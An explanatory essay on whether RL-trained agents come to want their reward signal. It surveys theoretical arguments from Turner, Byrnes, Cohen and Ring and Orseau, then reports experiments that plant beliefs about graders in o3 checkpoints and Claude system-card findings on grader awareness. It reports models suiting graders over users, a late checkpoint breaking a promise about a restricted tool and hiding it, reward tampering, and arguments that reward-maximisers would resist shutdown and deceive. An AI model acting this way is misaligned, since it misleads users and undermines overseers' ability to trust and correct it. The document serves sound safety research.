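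## Why would a learner come to want its reward signal, or something else?

The father in Schroeder's theory learns through a reward signal, but what he wants is for his daughter to be safe. AI researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning usually produces desires like his or a desire for reward itself. They often have different learners in mind. Some learners only become more likely to repeat what has worked, others plan with a model of the world, and others are imaginary agents that maximise reward by definition.

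### What does reward strengthen?

Alex Turner's argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly. When an action brings more reward than usual, these methods make it more likely in similar situations. If the policy is a neural network, they do this by changing the network's connections, which also changes the computations that produced the action.

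Turner gives the example of someone going out for pizza with friends. On the way, she thinks that seeing them will be fun, that the shop is nearby and that she should get out her wallet. Her first bite produces reward, and credit assignment makes many of these thoughts more likely next time, though none of them is about reward. If she had also been thinking that pizza would activate her reward circuitry, that thought would have grown stronger too, and she might eventually have come to care about reward for its own sake. Turner accepts that this can lead to wireheading, but sees no reason to expect such thoughts to dominate. By the same reasoning, a robot that tidies a blue room could have learned to tidy in order to see blue walls.

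In another of Turner's examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot later works out that the button changes its network. It can foresee that pressing the button would make it want to press it again, and that it would then stop collecting rubbish. Since it wants the rubbish collected, it leaves the button alone. Turner thinks most people avoid wireheading for the same reason. Quintin Pope, who helped to develop the argument, adds that the robot might still seize the button to stop anyone else from changing its values. An onlooker could easily mistake this for a desire for reward.

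Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. This is close to claim 3, that the learner prefers the signal without the source. Turner denies that reinforcement learning makes this likely, but expects capable agents to have a weaker desire for reward alongside their other desires.

The argument has limits, several of which Turner points out. A 2023 note restricts it to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. Turner had not worked out what happens when training starts from a language model that has already learned from text. Turner also later corrected the original essay's claim that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, because this isn't true of policy gradients in general. The argument still relies on the conjecture that training builds most easily on ideas the network is already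 using, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the algorithm.

### A button the learner hardly ever presses

Suppose that in each episode a learner either does a task, for a reward of 1, or presses a button, for a reward of 10. It presses with probability π, so its average reward is J = 10π + (1 − π), or 1 + 9π. A simple policy keeps a score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities. The expected gradient on the button's score, which is the average push that training gives it, is

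π(10 − J)

| Chance of pressing, π | Average reward, J | Expected gradient on the button | Chance of no press in 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5.5 | 2.25 | Practically 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.09 | 0.089 | Practically 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0009 | 0.0009 | 37% |
| 1 in a million | 1.000009 | 0.000009 | 99% |

The button is worth ten times as much as the task in every row. The gradient shrinks because the learner gets evidence about the button only by pressing it. A learner with a one-in-a-million chance of pressing the button will usually finish 10,000 episodes without ever pressing it.

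If the learner compares each reward with J and has a learning rate of 0.1, one press raises the button's score by about 0.9 and lowers the task's by the same amount, which multiplies the odds of pressing by about six. After roughly eight presses, the learner presses more than half the time. The first press takes a million episodes on average, but the next seven together take only about 200,000.

Textbook proofs that a learner will find the policy with the highest reward typically assume that it tries every action often enough. Turner objects that a real agent that did this would soon destroy itself. If the proofs applied to people, someone would have to cross the world to try cocaine merely because it would be very rewarding. Turner advises keeping the reward button away from an agent until it can foresee how pressing the button would change it. This advice implies that an agent that found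 the button early while exploring might well become hooked.

The gradient calculation also helps resolve a disagreement in the comments on Turner's essay. Wei Dai imagined a learner that receives its reward as an input, becomes curious about the number and wonders whether to increase it. Training would then favour the answer "yes". Pope replied that there is no gradient in that direction unless the learner explores it. Matthew Gray thought there clearly was one, and that a learner might be hooked the first time it considered trying harder for reward. The expected gradient does exist, but as Oliver Sourbut explained, a learner that samples its own actions can't reinforce one it has never tried, except through generalization. That exception could matter, because a robot that has earned reward by pressing other buttons might press this one too.

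Turner and Wei Dai disagree mainly about exploration. Turner expects the learner to develop other desires, and the foresight to protect them, before it starts trying to increase its reward. Wei Dai expects a curious learner to consider increasing its reward during ordinary training. Considering an idea is much easier than carrying out a plan to reach a distant button, so the one-in-a-million row may not apply to thoughts.

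### Does selection produce reward-seekers?

Turner disputes the common argument that training will produce policies that aim at reward because it selects policies that get high reward. Turner replies that this selection equally favours policies that aim at anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training equally favours robots that pursue reward, the goal or red things.

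Turner also compares training with evolution. Evolution selected our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success at passing on their genes, including through relatives. It produced people who want food, sex and children, but few who set out to maximise their genetic fitness. So selecting creatures for a quantity doesn't guarantee that they will aim at it.

The AI researcher Michael Cohen responds to this comparison in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He considers evolution a slow and clumsy optimiser that is still acting on humans. It can adapt people to sperm banks, for instance, only after sperm banks exist and some people have had more children than others. A reinforcement learning algorithm with a model of the world could simulate situations in which an old shortcut fails, and correct the policy before it encountered them.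 Better algorithms would therefore discard policies that fall short on reward much faster than evolution removes people who fall short on fitness.

The comparison with evolution shows that the selection argument is invalid as it stands, but it gives little evidence of how often training will produce reward-seekers. For almost all of human history nobody had the concept of a gene, so evolution could not favour thoughts about genetic fitness. A learner that understands its own training has a concept of reward, so training could favour thoughts about reward.

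Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, objects more directly to Turner that reward and the task rarely match perfectly, even during training. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 5 in every 100 correct answers because they lack a certain phrase. A policy that tries only to do the task gets reward 95 times in 100, while one that works out what the grader accepts gets it every time. The learner meets these errors throughout its training, so it does not have to stumble on a one-in-a-million action. Lukas Finnveden adds that an AI trained on human ratings could almost always do slightly better by thinking about what the raters will like.

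Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, answers that a slight advantage in reward may not decide the outcome. Many training methods also favour simpler networks, for example, which could favour a policy that gets slightly less reward. A learner that already wants to complete the task, and understands how training works, might also avoid trying things that would change what it wants. Daniel Filan doubts that it would avoid them for long, because varied training also rewards a general habit of trying new things. Turner thinks that habit would change too, so that the learner explored only where it didn't expect its values to drift.

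Christiano and Turner therefore disagree about how often reward departs from the task in situations the learner actually meets. If it never does, wanting reward brings no advantage. If it departs in one fixed way, such as when the grader favors a certain phrase, the learner can learn to add that phrase without thinking about reward. If the grader makes hundreds of different errors, working out what the grader will reward becomes more useful than learning hundreds of separate tricks.

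Reward alone may not determine what a learner comes to want. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) argues that a desire for reward, a collection of learned habits and an almost arbitrary long-term goal can all produce behaviour that training favours. An agent with an unrelated goal might seek reward during training as a means to that goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) considers reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because reward is a simple goal that an agent can pursue directly, but argues that the same reasoning supports several similar goals. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the model leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its motives. Turner's robot reflects in this way when it foresees the effect of pressing the button and decides not to.

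### Buttons and wires

Turner's argument is about learners that may have no built-in planner. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), Byrnes considers agents with a built-in planner. These agents learn a model of the world and a value function, then choose plans that the value function rates highly. They can't use their reward function to score an imagined event. They find out the reward only by experiencing the event, so they have to judge a new plan by the values they already have.

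Byrnes pictures such a system as an agent that has desires, plus a "little demon" that edits them. When reward is higher than predicted from the agent's desires, the demon makes whatever the agent is thinking about more desirable. The demon doesn't understand the world or what the desires mean. The whole system adjusts towards higher reward, but the agent, which makes the plans, tries to get what the demon has made desirable.

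In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes applies this to an agent whose only source of reward is a button on a wall. If the agent can see someone press it, perhaps through a video feed, Byrnes expects the agent to want it pressed. The press is easy to notice and reliably comes just before the reward, so credit assignment gives it value. The agent first has to experience a few rewarded presses, because hearing about the button isn't enough, just as people don't get addicted to a drug by reading about it. It wouldn't need millions of presses, because it could plan how to get more after only a few, as someone who has enjoyed one meal at a restaurant can book another table and work out which bus to take.

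A wire behind the wall carries the signal from the button to the agent's reward function. The agent may know this without wanting to strip the wire and send the current itself. This resembles Kamin's blocking effect, because the sight of the press already predicts the reward. Suppose each press gives r = 1 and the learning rate is one half. After four presses, the value of seeing a press is 0.94. If the agent only now learns about the wire, the next press produces an error of just 0.06. That leaves little unexplained reward to make the idea of current in the wire attractive.

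But if the agent touches the bare wire by accident, it gets a reward of 1 when it expected none. The prediction error is 1, and the value of touching the wire rises from 0 to 0.5. After a few more touches, the agent will want the wire too. Byrnes calls the principle "finders keepers", because the first idea that predicts a reward tends to keep the credit. A child learns that sweets are rewarding and later learns that they cause certain signals in the brain, but that fact alone doesn't make the child want the signals. The signal's timing also makes it less likely to get credit, if credit goes mainly to events slightly before the reward.

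Some credit may still go to the reward itself, since an agent could be thinking about reward when a surprise occurs. Byrnes therefore distinguishes a weak drive for reward, which favours more reward when other things are equal, from a strong drive, which excludes all other goals. Demon-style learning would readily produce a weak drive, but it would produce a strong one only if nearly all the credit went to reward.

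This account depends on how the value function generalizes, which Byrnes admits is hard to predict. One worry is that as agents become more perceptive, they would care about things closer to the reward, first the button, then the wire, then the number in their own memory. A simple agent might be content with a recording of someone pressing the button, but if it keeps learning, it will soon lose interest because no reward follows. An agent whose value function rated the wire highly from the start, perhaps because the wire resembles other things that brought reward, might try using it once and become hooked.

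Jacob Cannell raises a deeper objection in the comments on Turner's essay. He argues that an agent that can predict how reward will change its desires can surely predict the reward too, so if it passes up a higher reward, it isn't using its ability to plan for reward. Turner and Byrnes would agree that the agent can predict the reward, but they dispute how it evaluates that prediction. Cannell assumes that a planner chooses whatever it expects to bring more reward. On Byrnes's account, the planner judges the whole future by its present desires, so it may see a future with more reward but no button as a loss.

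An agent could be dangerous whether it wanted its reward button pressed or wanted something else. Byrnes calls the reward button a terrible plan, because a powerful agent that wanted it pressed might seize it, drug people into pressing it or build a robot to press it forever. Hiding the button would change what the agent wanted, but might not make the agent safer. Byrnes thinks that if reward arrived after each good email and the agent never saw the button pressed, sending the email would come to feel satisfying in itself, like swallowing food when hungry.

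One reader suggested that an agent might treat its desire for the button as foreign and try to remove it, as some people with addictions want to stop wanting a drug. Byrnes replied that such people have other desires that compete with their desire for the drug. In the button scheme, the programmers would first remove the agent's other desires, so it would have no reason to remove its desire for the button.

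### When a learner becomes a planner

Policy-gradient training can itself produce a planner. If a network with no inputs and no memory chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives reward, training makes it choose left. When the reward moves to the right lever, the network keeps choosing left until further training slowly changes its connections.

If the network also has a memory, receives the reward as an input after each choice, and is trained in a world where the levers sometimes swap, it can learn to switch levers without further training. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the network behaves like someone who is 99% sure of having the good lever. An unrewarded pull is four times as likely with the bad lever, so with each one in a row, the odds of having the bad lever rise from 1:99 to 4:99, 16:99, 64:99 and 256:99. After the fourth,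 the other lever is the better choice. A network that switches at this point acts as though it were reasoning about where the reward is, although the algorithm that trained it has no model of levers or anything else.

Turner restricts the argument to policy-gradient methods, which only reinforce past actions but can still produce a network that plans ahead. Conversely, training can compress a slow planner's choices into quick habits. Turner's argument requires the trained network's motives to reflect the thoughts that reward happened to reinforce. In an environment that keeps changing, those may be thoughts about how to get reward.

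Even so, the network with the levers doesn't clearly want its reward signal. Once training has stopped, no quantity is adjusting its connections. The network is tracking a number on its input, which was always an accurate copy of the reward during training. To find out whether it wanted that number or the lever that produces reward, researchers would have to show it a false number, and they couldn't predict from its training what it would do.

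Training on many kinds of task may also encourage a general desire for reward. An agent that has earned reward for solving mazes, writing sonnets and fixing software could acquire a separate motive for each activity, or a single motive to do whatever brings reward, which every task would strengthen. Turner acknowledges this possibility, but notes that training would equally favour agents that simply like the rewarded activities. A more capable learner is better at noticing what its rewarded activities have in common, so the general motive might become more likely as learners improve. But the agent may also have followed an instruction or pleased a user in each activity, and a desire to do either would generalize to new tasks almost as well.

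Predicting reward more accurately makes a planner pursue it more closely only if the planner already chooses by predicted reward, although some people expect this of smarter planners in general. If a planner instead chooses by what it expects to happen to its friends or its rubbish bins, better predictions will make it better at protecting them.

### Testing where reward comes from

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably try to take control of its reward. On the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen explains the argument with an imaginary box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which correctly measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as reward. The designers hope the agent will learn to improve the world.

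After some experience, the agent could explain its rewards in two ways. In what Cohen calls the distal model, reward equals the number on the box, while in the proximal model, it equals the number the camera sees. Both models fit the agent's entire history, because the camera has always shown the number on the box. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. If it does, its reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. From then on, the surest way to get reward is to control what the camera sees.

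Cohen sets out six assumptions behind this argument:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will pay for useful information.
3. It doesn't consider the proximal model vastly less likely than the distal one.
4. Testing the two models is cheap.
5. The agent has enough options that some course of action would give it lasting control of its reward.
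6. It can defeat people who try to stop it.

A made-up example shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose honest work brings a reward of 0.6 a day, control of the camera would bring 1.0, and the agent cares about the next 1,000 days. Control would then bring an extra 400 in total. If a test means losing one day's reward, it is worthwhile whenever the agent gives the proximal model a probability above 0.6/400, or 0.15%. If the agent cares about only one more day, control would bring an extra 0.4, which is less than the 0.6 lost by testing, so the test isn't worthwhile even if the agent is certain that the proximal model is right. This is one reason Cohen is interested in agents that care only about the near future.

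The third assumption fails for a chess program. The idea that reward comes from winning at chess is far simpler than the idea that a computer on Earth is simulating a chess game and sending out a number, and the program would have no practical way to test the more complex idea by moving pieces. The assumption is more plausible for an agent that constantly works with computers and cameras and needs detailed models of them. Cohen doesn't regard the second assumption as inevitable either, and has designed a deliberately pessimistic agent for which it fails.

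Cohen thinks the argument survives Turner's objection. An agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games can't know in advance what each game requires, so it has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing. It can interfere with any observation that arrives through a physical device. Cohen also finds it hard to believe that an agent could earn far more reward than any person does without trying to earn it.

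A critic can accept that the agent learns from the score without accepting that it wants the score. A player who wants to win fairly already knows her goal. She will watch the score closely to work out the rules, but she has no reason to paint a higher number on the screen. For Cohen's agent, the observations determine the goal as well as how to reach it. Turner and Cohen therefore disagree about whether a highly trained agent still uses its reward to learn what to want.

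Scores in ordinary games can't settle this, because the honest player and Cohen's agent would do equally well in any game that can't be rigged. Training would separate them only if it included games in which an agent could get a higher score by rigging it. It would then favour the agent that rigged the score, as Christiano's objection implies.

### The delusion box

There is less room to dispute that an agent wants its reward signal when it maximises reward by definition. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computable world that fits its experience, gives simpler worlds more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. Ring and Orseau added a "delusion box", which is any device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they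 reach it. They compared four agents that plan in the same general way but maximise different things.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it observes | Yes, to give itself full reward |
| Goal-seeking | Observing, as soon as possible, that it has reached a goal | Yes, if faking the observations is quicker |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of what it will observe | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
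| Knowledge-seeking | Information about its environment | Not consistently, because the box hides what it wants to learn |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, let P be the probability that the box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward the agent expects per step if it leaves the box alone. The maximum reward is 1. Trying to use the box is worth more than P, since the agent gets full reward if the box is there. Leaving it alone is worth less than Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get full reward in every world without a box. The agent must therefore use the box by the time that

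P > 1/(2 − r̄)

The agent will use the box once it is more than 67% sure that the box exists if honest work brings 0.5, but it may hold off until it is 91% sure if honest work brings 0.9. Bill Hibbard notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that such arguments are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau present them as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems. Still, an agent that cares only about a number and can set it to its maximum has an obvious reason to do so.

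An agent that had rigged its reward would not necessarily become idle. Ring and Orseau also let the environment change the agent's program, which in effect makes the agent mortal. The reinforcement-learning agent is guaranteed full reward as long as it exists, so it behaves like an agent whose only aim is survival. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly concludes that a capable AI that took reward maximisation seriously would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, and to deceive them until they no longer could.

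Turner accepts that AIXI would wirehead, but doubts that any real training process produces something like AIXI. This is compatible with Ring and Orseau's conclusion, because they start with an agent that already chooses by the reward it will observe, while Turner and Byrnes ask whether learning would ever create one.

A designer could also build a planner that turns down the delusion box. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the box a precise counterpart of Olds and Milner's lever for an agent that learns from reward. He proposes giving agents goals about the state of the world, as their own models represent it, instead of about what they observe. Such an agent would turn down the box because it would not expect the box to improve the world. He gives the same reason for not taking methamphetamine, which he expects would make him stop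 caring about his wife and his health.

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter suggest a related design in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. The agent uses its current reward function to judge every possible future, including those in which that function has changed. Suppose an agent now gets 1 for each diamond it collects and could rewrite its program to get 100 for each rock. A standard learner that had discovered this option would rewrite the program and collect rocks. An agent of the new design would score a future full of rocks at zero and leave the program alone. In a test, a standard learner learned to tamper with its reward, while an agent of the new design did not.

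Judging the future by the current reward function protects that function but not the information that goes into it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a fault in its satellite receiver. The fault lets the car appear to have reached its destination, so it stops driving. If the car's current reward function checks only the receiver's reading, judging the future by that function will not make the car finish the trip.

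## Do AI models trained by reinforcement learning pursue their reward?

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent that had learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent earned its reward by collecting the coin and became good at it. But when the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. Højmark and colleagues cite this as an example of right outputs for the wrong reasons.

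Reward had strengthened running to the right, as claim 1 requires, but nothing suggests that the agent wanted reward. It pursued something that had always accompanied reward, just as Turner's robot might have learned to head for red objects. The agent probably had no concept of reward. Language models, by contrast, have read about reinforcement learning, and many reason in words before they answer. In their training, giving the grader what it accepts always accompanies reward, and they can think about what the grader will accept.

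### Same code, different aims

As long as the grader and the programmer agree on what good code is, a model that aims to help the programmer and a model that aims to get the grader's approval will both write code that works, so training can't distinguish between them.

The simplest test is to write a prompt in which the request conflicts with what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the shorter account of their study. They tested a late checkpoint (a copy saved late in training) of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They asked it for a random odd number, but a stray-looking note in the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

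This looks like claim 3, that a learner prefers the signal without the source to the source without the signal, because the model gave up what the user wanted for the grader's approval. But the researchers picked this transcript because it was striking, and the model may have read the note as a correction to the request. In a wider set of such tests, two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and acted to suit it in 39–42%, so they sometimes acted to suit the grader without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

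Prompts also make models suspect a test. One model chose the users' preference over the grader's because it expected graders to reward that answer. Another treated the grader's stated preference as a trap. A reward-seeking model that recognises this kind of test may give the same answer as a helpful model.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs before the test by finetuning them, which means training them further on new material. They had a language model write thousands of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, and then trained the model under study to predict the text. In some of the documents, OpenAI's automated graders preferred list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, to ordinary loops. The documents never described how AI models responded to the grader's preferences,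 so the model had no behaviour to copy.

An early version of the method had a flaw. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which a fictional European law required comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership supported the law, so it used comprehensions. Similarly, a helpful model might learn what the grader likes and infer that users like it too.

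To prevent this, the researchers gave the grader and the users opposite preferences. One copy of a model read that the grader preferred comprehensions and that users preferred loops, and a second copy read the reverse. Each copy received about 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about users. Both copies then wrote code for tasks that mentioned neither preference. If the first copy used comprehensions more often than the second, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'.

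The method resembles Adams and Dickinson's devaluation test, but it changes a belief about the grader instead of the value of a food pellet. The researchers never rewarded either copy of the model for following the documents, so trial and error can't explain a difference between the copies.

The size of the difference depends on how common comprehensions were to begin with. A model that uses them in 98% of its answers has little room to use them more. The researchers therefore compare log odds. If R is the share of answers with comprehensions, the log odds are

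logit R = ln(R / (1 − R))

and the gap is

Δ = logit R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − logit R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. A rise from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5 and adds 0.41 to the log odds. A rise from 98% to 99% is only one percentage point, but it multiplies the odds by about 2 and adds 0.70 to the log odds. The log odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so the researchers add one imaginary answer of each kind. For example, if none of 300 answers contains a comprehension, they count the rate as 1 in 302.

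The researchers used three choices of coding style that have no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors gracefully or letting the program fail at once. They compared the grader with users and OpenAI's leadership, and also included the fictional European law, which a model should have little reason to satisfy.

### Does the measure find the right aim?

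Nobody knows in advance what an ordinary model is aiming at, so Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on models whose aims they had chosen. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party for all three. For example, the version trained to please the grader used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them and users preferred loops than when those preferences were reversed.

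The version trained to please users did less well, leaning slightly towards the grader on the other three coding tests when the preferences of users and the grader conflicted. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and the extra training only partly reversed this. The method is therefore more reliable for comparing versions of a model than for deciding whom a single model most wants to please. Documents about one party may also be more convincing than documents about another, which would bias a single score but not a comparison between versions that read the same documents.

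A more independent check came from Redwood Research, which had trained two models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks they could pass by cheating. Both learned to cheat. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model used comprehensions when the grader preferred them. The averages cover conflicts with users, OpenAI's leadership and the European law.

| Model | Average gap, original | Average gap, after learning to cheat | Gap against users, original | Gap against users, after learning to cheat |
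|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 | 29 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 | 0 | 7 |

Both models had learned essentially one way to cheat, which they could have repeated from habit without taking the grader into account. Such a habit would not make a model's behavior depend on whether its grader favored loops. The increase for gpt-oss-120b therefore suggests that it had learned a more general strategy of finding out what the grader rewards and supplying it.

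The change was much smaller in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese company's model. Redwood Research had already noticed that Kimi reasoned less about reward than gpt-oss-120b and took longer to start seeking it. The smaller change is consistent with this, but documents about OpenAI's graders may also have less effect on another company's model.

### The longer o3 trained, the more the grader mattered

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run meant to make o3 more capable. None had received safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three matters of style, six pairs of parties and two directions of preference. They then tested the copies on 14 kinds of coding task.

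On average, the models' tendency to side with the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the grader disagreed with users, OpenAI's leadership or the European law. In conflicts that did not involve the grader, the gaps changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had just become better at absorbing documents, those gaps would probably have grown too. The researchers concluded that several other explanations did not account for the rise either, including that longer reasoning gave later checkpoints more chances to recall the documents.

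The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task that involved a promise. It was smaller and less certain on coding tasks with an ethical dilemma and on longer programming exercises. The researchers don't know why, but copies may have recalled the documents less often on those tasks.

The promise task tested whether a model would break its word, which is more serious than a change in style. The model needs a restricted tool to finish a programming task, but to get access, it must promise a supervisor that it will not use that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other set, their preferences were reversed. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise, with the odds and log odds calculated from those rates.

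| Checkpoint | Broke promise when grader rewards finishing | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty | Odds multiplied by | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 | 4.2 |

Learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task hardly changed the late checkpoint's behaviour, since it had broken its promise about as often before reading any documents. When it learned instead that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time, even though in those documents OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. Its honesty therefore depended on what it thought the grader would reward.

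The early checkpoint broke its promise less often than usual after reading either set. Both sets discussed honesty at length, which probably made the checkpoint more honest regardless of which party wanted honesty.

The pattern recurred when a model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying a report to a regulator. Beliefs about the grader had little effect on the early checkpoint but a large effect on the late one. In one transcript from the promise task, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then worked out that keeping its word would make the grader's tests fail, so it broke the promise and did not tell the user. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, but it fits the overall rates.

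These results support much of claim 2, that the learner represents the signal as an outcome and works to get it. The late checkpoint represented what the grader would approve, and its behaviour changed when that belief changed. The results also come closer to supporting claim 4 than any animal experiment does, because the documents stated what earns reward and the model acted on this information.

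However, they don't fully establish claim 4. A student who writes what an examiner likes may not care about marks for their own sake, and may just think the examiner decides what counts as a good answer. Similarly, a model trained with a grader might treat the grader's standards as the definition of the task, and so follow them without wanting reward.

The results are weaker evidence for claim 3. When a model used the quotation marks the grader preferred, its code could still work just as well for the user. When it broke its promise, it still finished the programming, which is the normal source of its reward. A better test would let the model choose between a high score for work it knew was useless and useful work it knew would score nothing.

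### How far the result reaches

The study covers one training run of one family of models, the tasks were mostly short programming tasks, and the checkpoints were never released. A reader of Højmark and colleagues expected safety training to make the models follow OpenAI's leadership in more of the conflicts, since that training teaches a model to follow its developer. The reader also thought a strict company policy on quotation marks was an odd preference to attribute to leadership. An odd preference could lower leadership's overall influence in the style tests, but it doesn't explain why the grader's influence grew during training.

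A model may also seek reward in one setting and not in another. It may think about graders when a task resembles its training exercises, but in ordinary conversation rely on simple habits of pleasing the user. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular range of situations. Since laboratories train models heavily on coding, these tests probably show more reward-seeking than everyday use would.

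Finetuning on the documents might also have changed more than the model's beliefs about the grader, and the researchers did not compare the original and finetuned models widely on unrelated tasks. To check how much the results varied by chance, they finetuned five copies of a smaller model on largely overlapping samples of documents. The copies used comprehensions in 82–86% of their answers, and most of the differences that the study reports are far larger than this four-point range.

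Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. Some copies could state the grader's preference when asked but seldom recalled it while working. A low score could therefore mean that a model doesn't seek reward, or that it didn't remember what would earn it. More capable models may also notice that someone has planted a belief in them and hide how they would act on it.

The measure doesn't show whether a model wants approval as an end or as a means, and asking the model is unlikely to help. *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* explains why, describing a model about to enter alignment training, which is meant to make it behave as its developers intend. Almost any question, especially one about reward, led the model to speculate at length about what the questioner wanted it to think. The resulting answers could support nearly any interpretation.

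The contrastive method might work better with different documents. One copy of a model could read that graders' scores determine how it will be retrained, and another copy could read that the laboratory discards the scores. The second copy should lose interest in the grader if the model seeks approval only to avoid retraining, but should keep seeking approval if the model wants it for its own sake.

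### Signs of the grader inside Claude

Some evidence comes from models' internal activity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a long report on the AI model's safety and abilities, describes cases early in training in which the model speculated about a grader that nobody had mentioned. For example, when a user asked it to add a post to a business's scheduling tool, it listed what "the grader probably checks". When another user asked it to schedule something for a date that had already passed, instead of asking the user about it, the model wondered whether the grader's clock was wrong.

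Anthropic found this concerning because it implied that the model, at that stage, put looking successful ahead of being successful. Anthropic saw no clear cases of such open reasoning in the final model, which also made fewer misleading claims about its work than earlier Claude models did.

A model might still represent a grader without mentioning it. Anthropic looked for this in tens of thousands of training episodes, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short English descriptions. It applied the tool at fifty random points in each episode, and a second model judged whether the descriptions concerned grading. In about 5% of episodes, the descriptions concerned grading even though it appeared in neither the task nor the model's own words. In 0.5% of all episodes, including some where grading was mentioned, the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to exploit the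 grader.

The 5% figure could be too low, because fifty points cover only a small part of a long episode, or too high, because the translating tool's output sometimes includes made-up details. Anthropic does not trust the method to give precise rates.

Even an accurate count would show only that the model represents graders. Claims 2 and 4 require this, but a model could represent graders without wanting their approval, just as a novelist can know that critics will review a book without wanting to please them. Højmark and colleagues describe such findings as evidence of grader awareness rather than direct measurements of reward-seeking.

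Anthropic went further in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, testing whether a model's awareness of the grader affects its behaviour. The experiments used a different version of the model from the one it released. Anthropic compared coding tasks where it thought the grader was easy to exploit with tasks where this was harder. Awareness of the grader was more common in the easily exploited tasks, where it increased during training. Most of the increase was in passive awareness that a grader existed, not in apparent attempts to exploit it.

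Anthropic then used a technique called steering to weaken the model's representation of grading. To find this representation, it recorded the model's internal activity at the end of a phrase about an assistant writing code, and again at the end of a phrase in which the assistant would also be graded. The difference between the two recordings gives a direction in that activity. Pushing the activity away from this direction while the model works should make the model represent grading less.

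When Anthropic steered the model away from the idea of grading, the model less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its good conduct or announced that it was following instructions. It also earned less reward, with the largest drop when Anthropic suppressed the idea of using a particular style to exploit an AI judge. As a control, Anthropic steered with the difference between sentences about a train arriving and sentences about a train leaving.

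This supports part of claim 2, since the model used something like a representation of its grader to earn reward. But the effect was mostly on presentation. The content of the solutions seemed largely unchanged, though Anthropic did not measure other effects systematically. Awareness of grading was also low when Anthropic's staff used the model for real work.

When Anthropic rewrote training tasks to look more like real use, the same habits became rarer and reward fell, but the model's awareness of the grader declined only modestly. So some of the habits must depend on other features of the training tasks. The model may have learned to announce its obedience in certain kinds of tasks without thinking of the grader every time.

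Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) suggests that a model can think about graders without cheating them. During training, the model mentioned grading more often in coding tasks it carried out as an agent than in tasks meant to teach good behaviour. It did so about as often as Claude Opus 5 on comparable coding tasks. Yet its rate of successful cheating in training was at or near the lowest of any recent Claude model.

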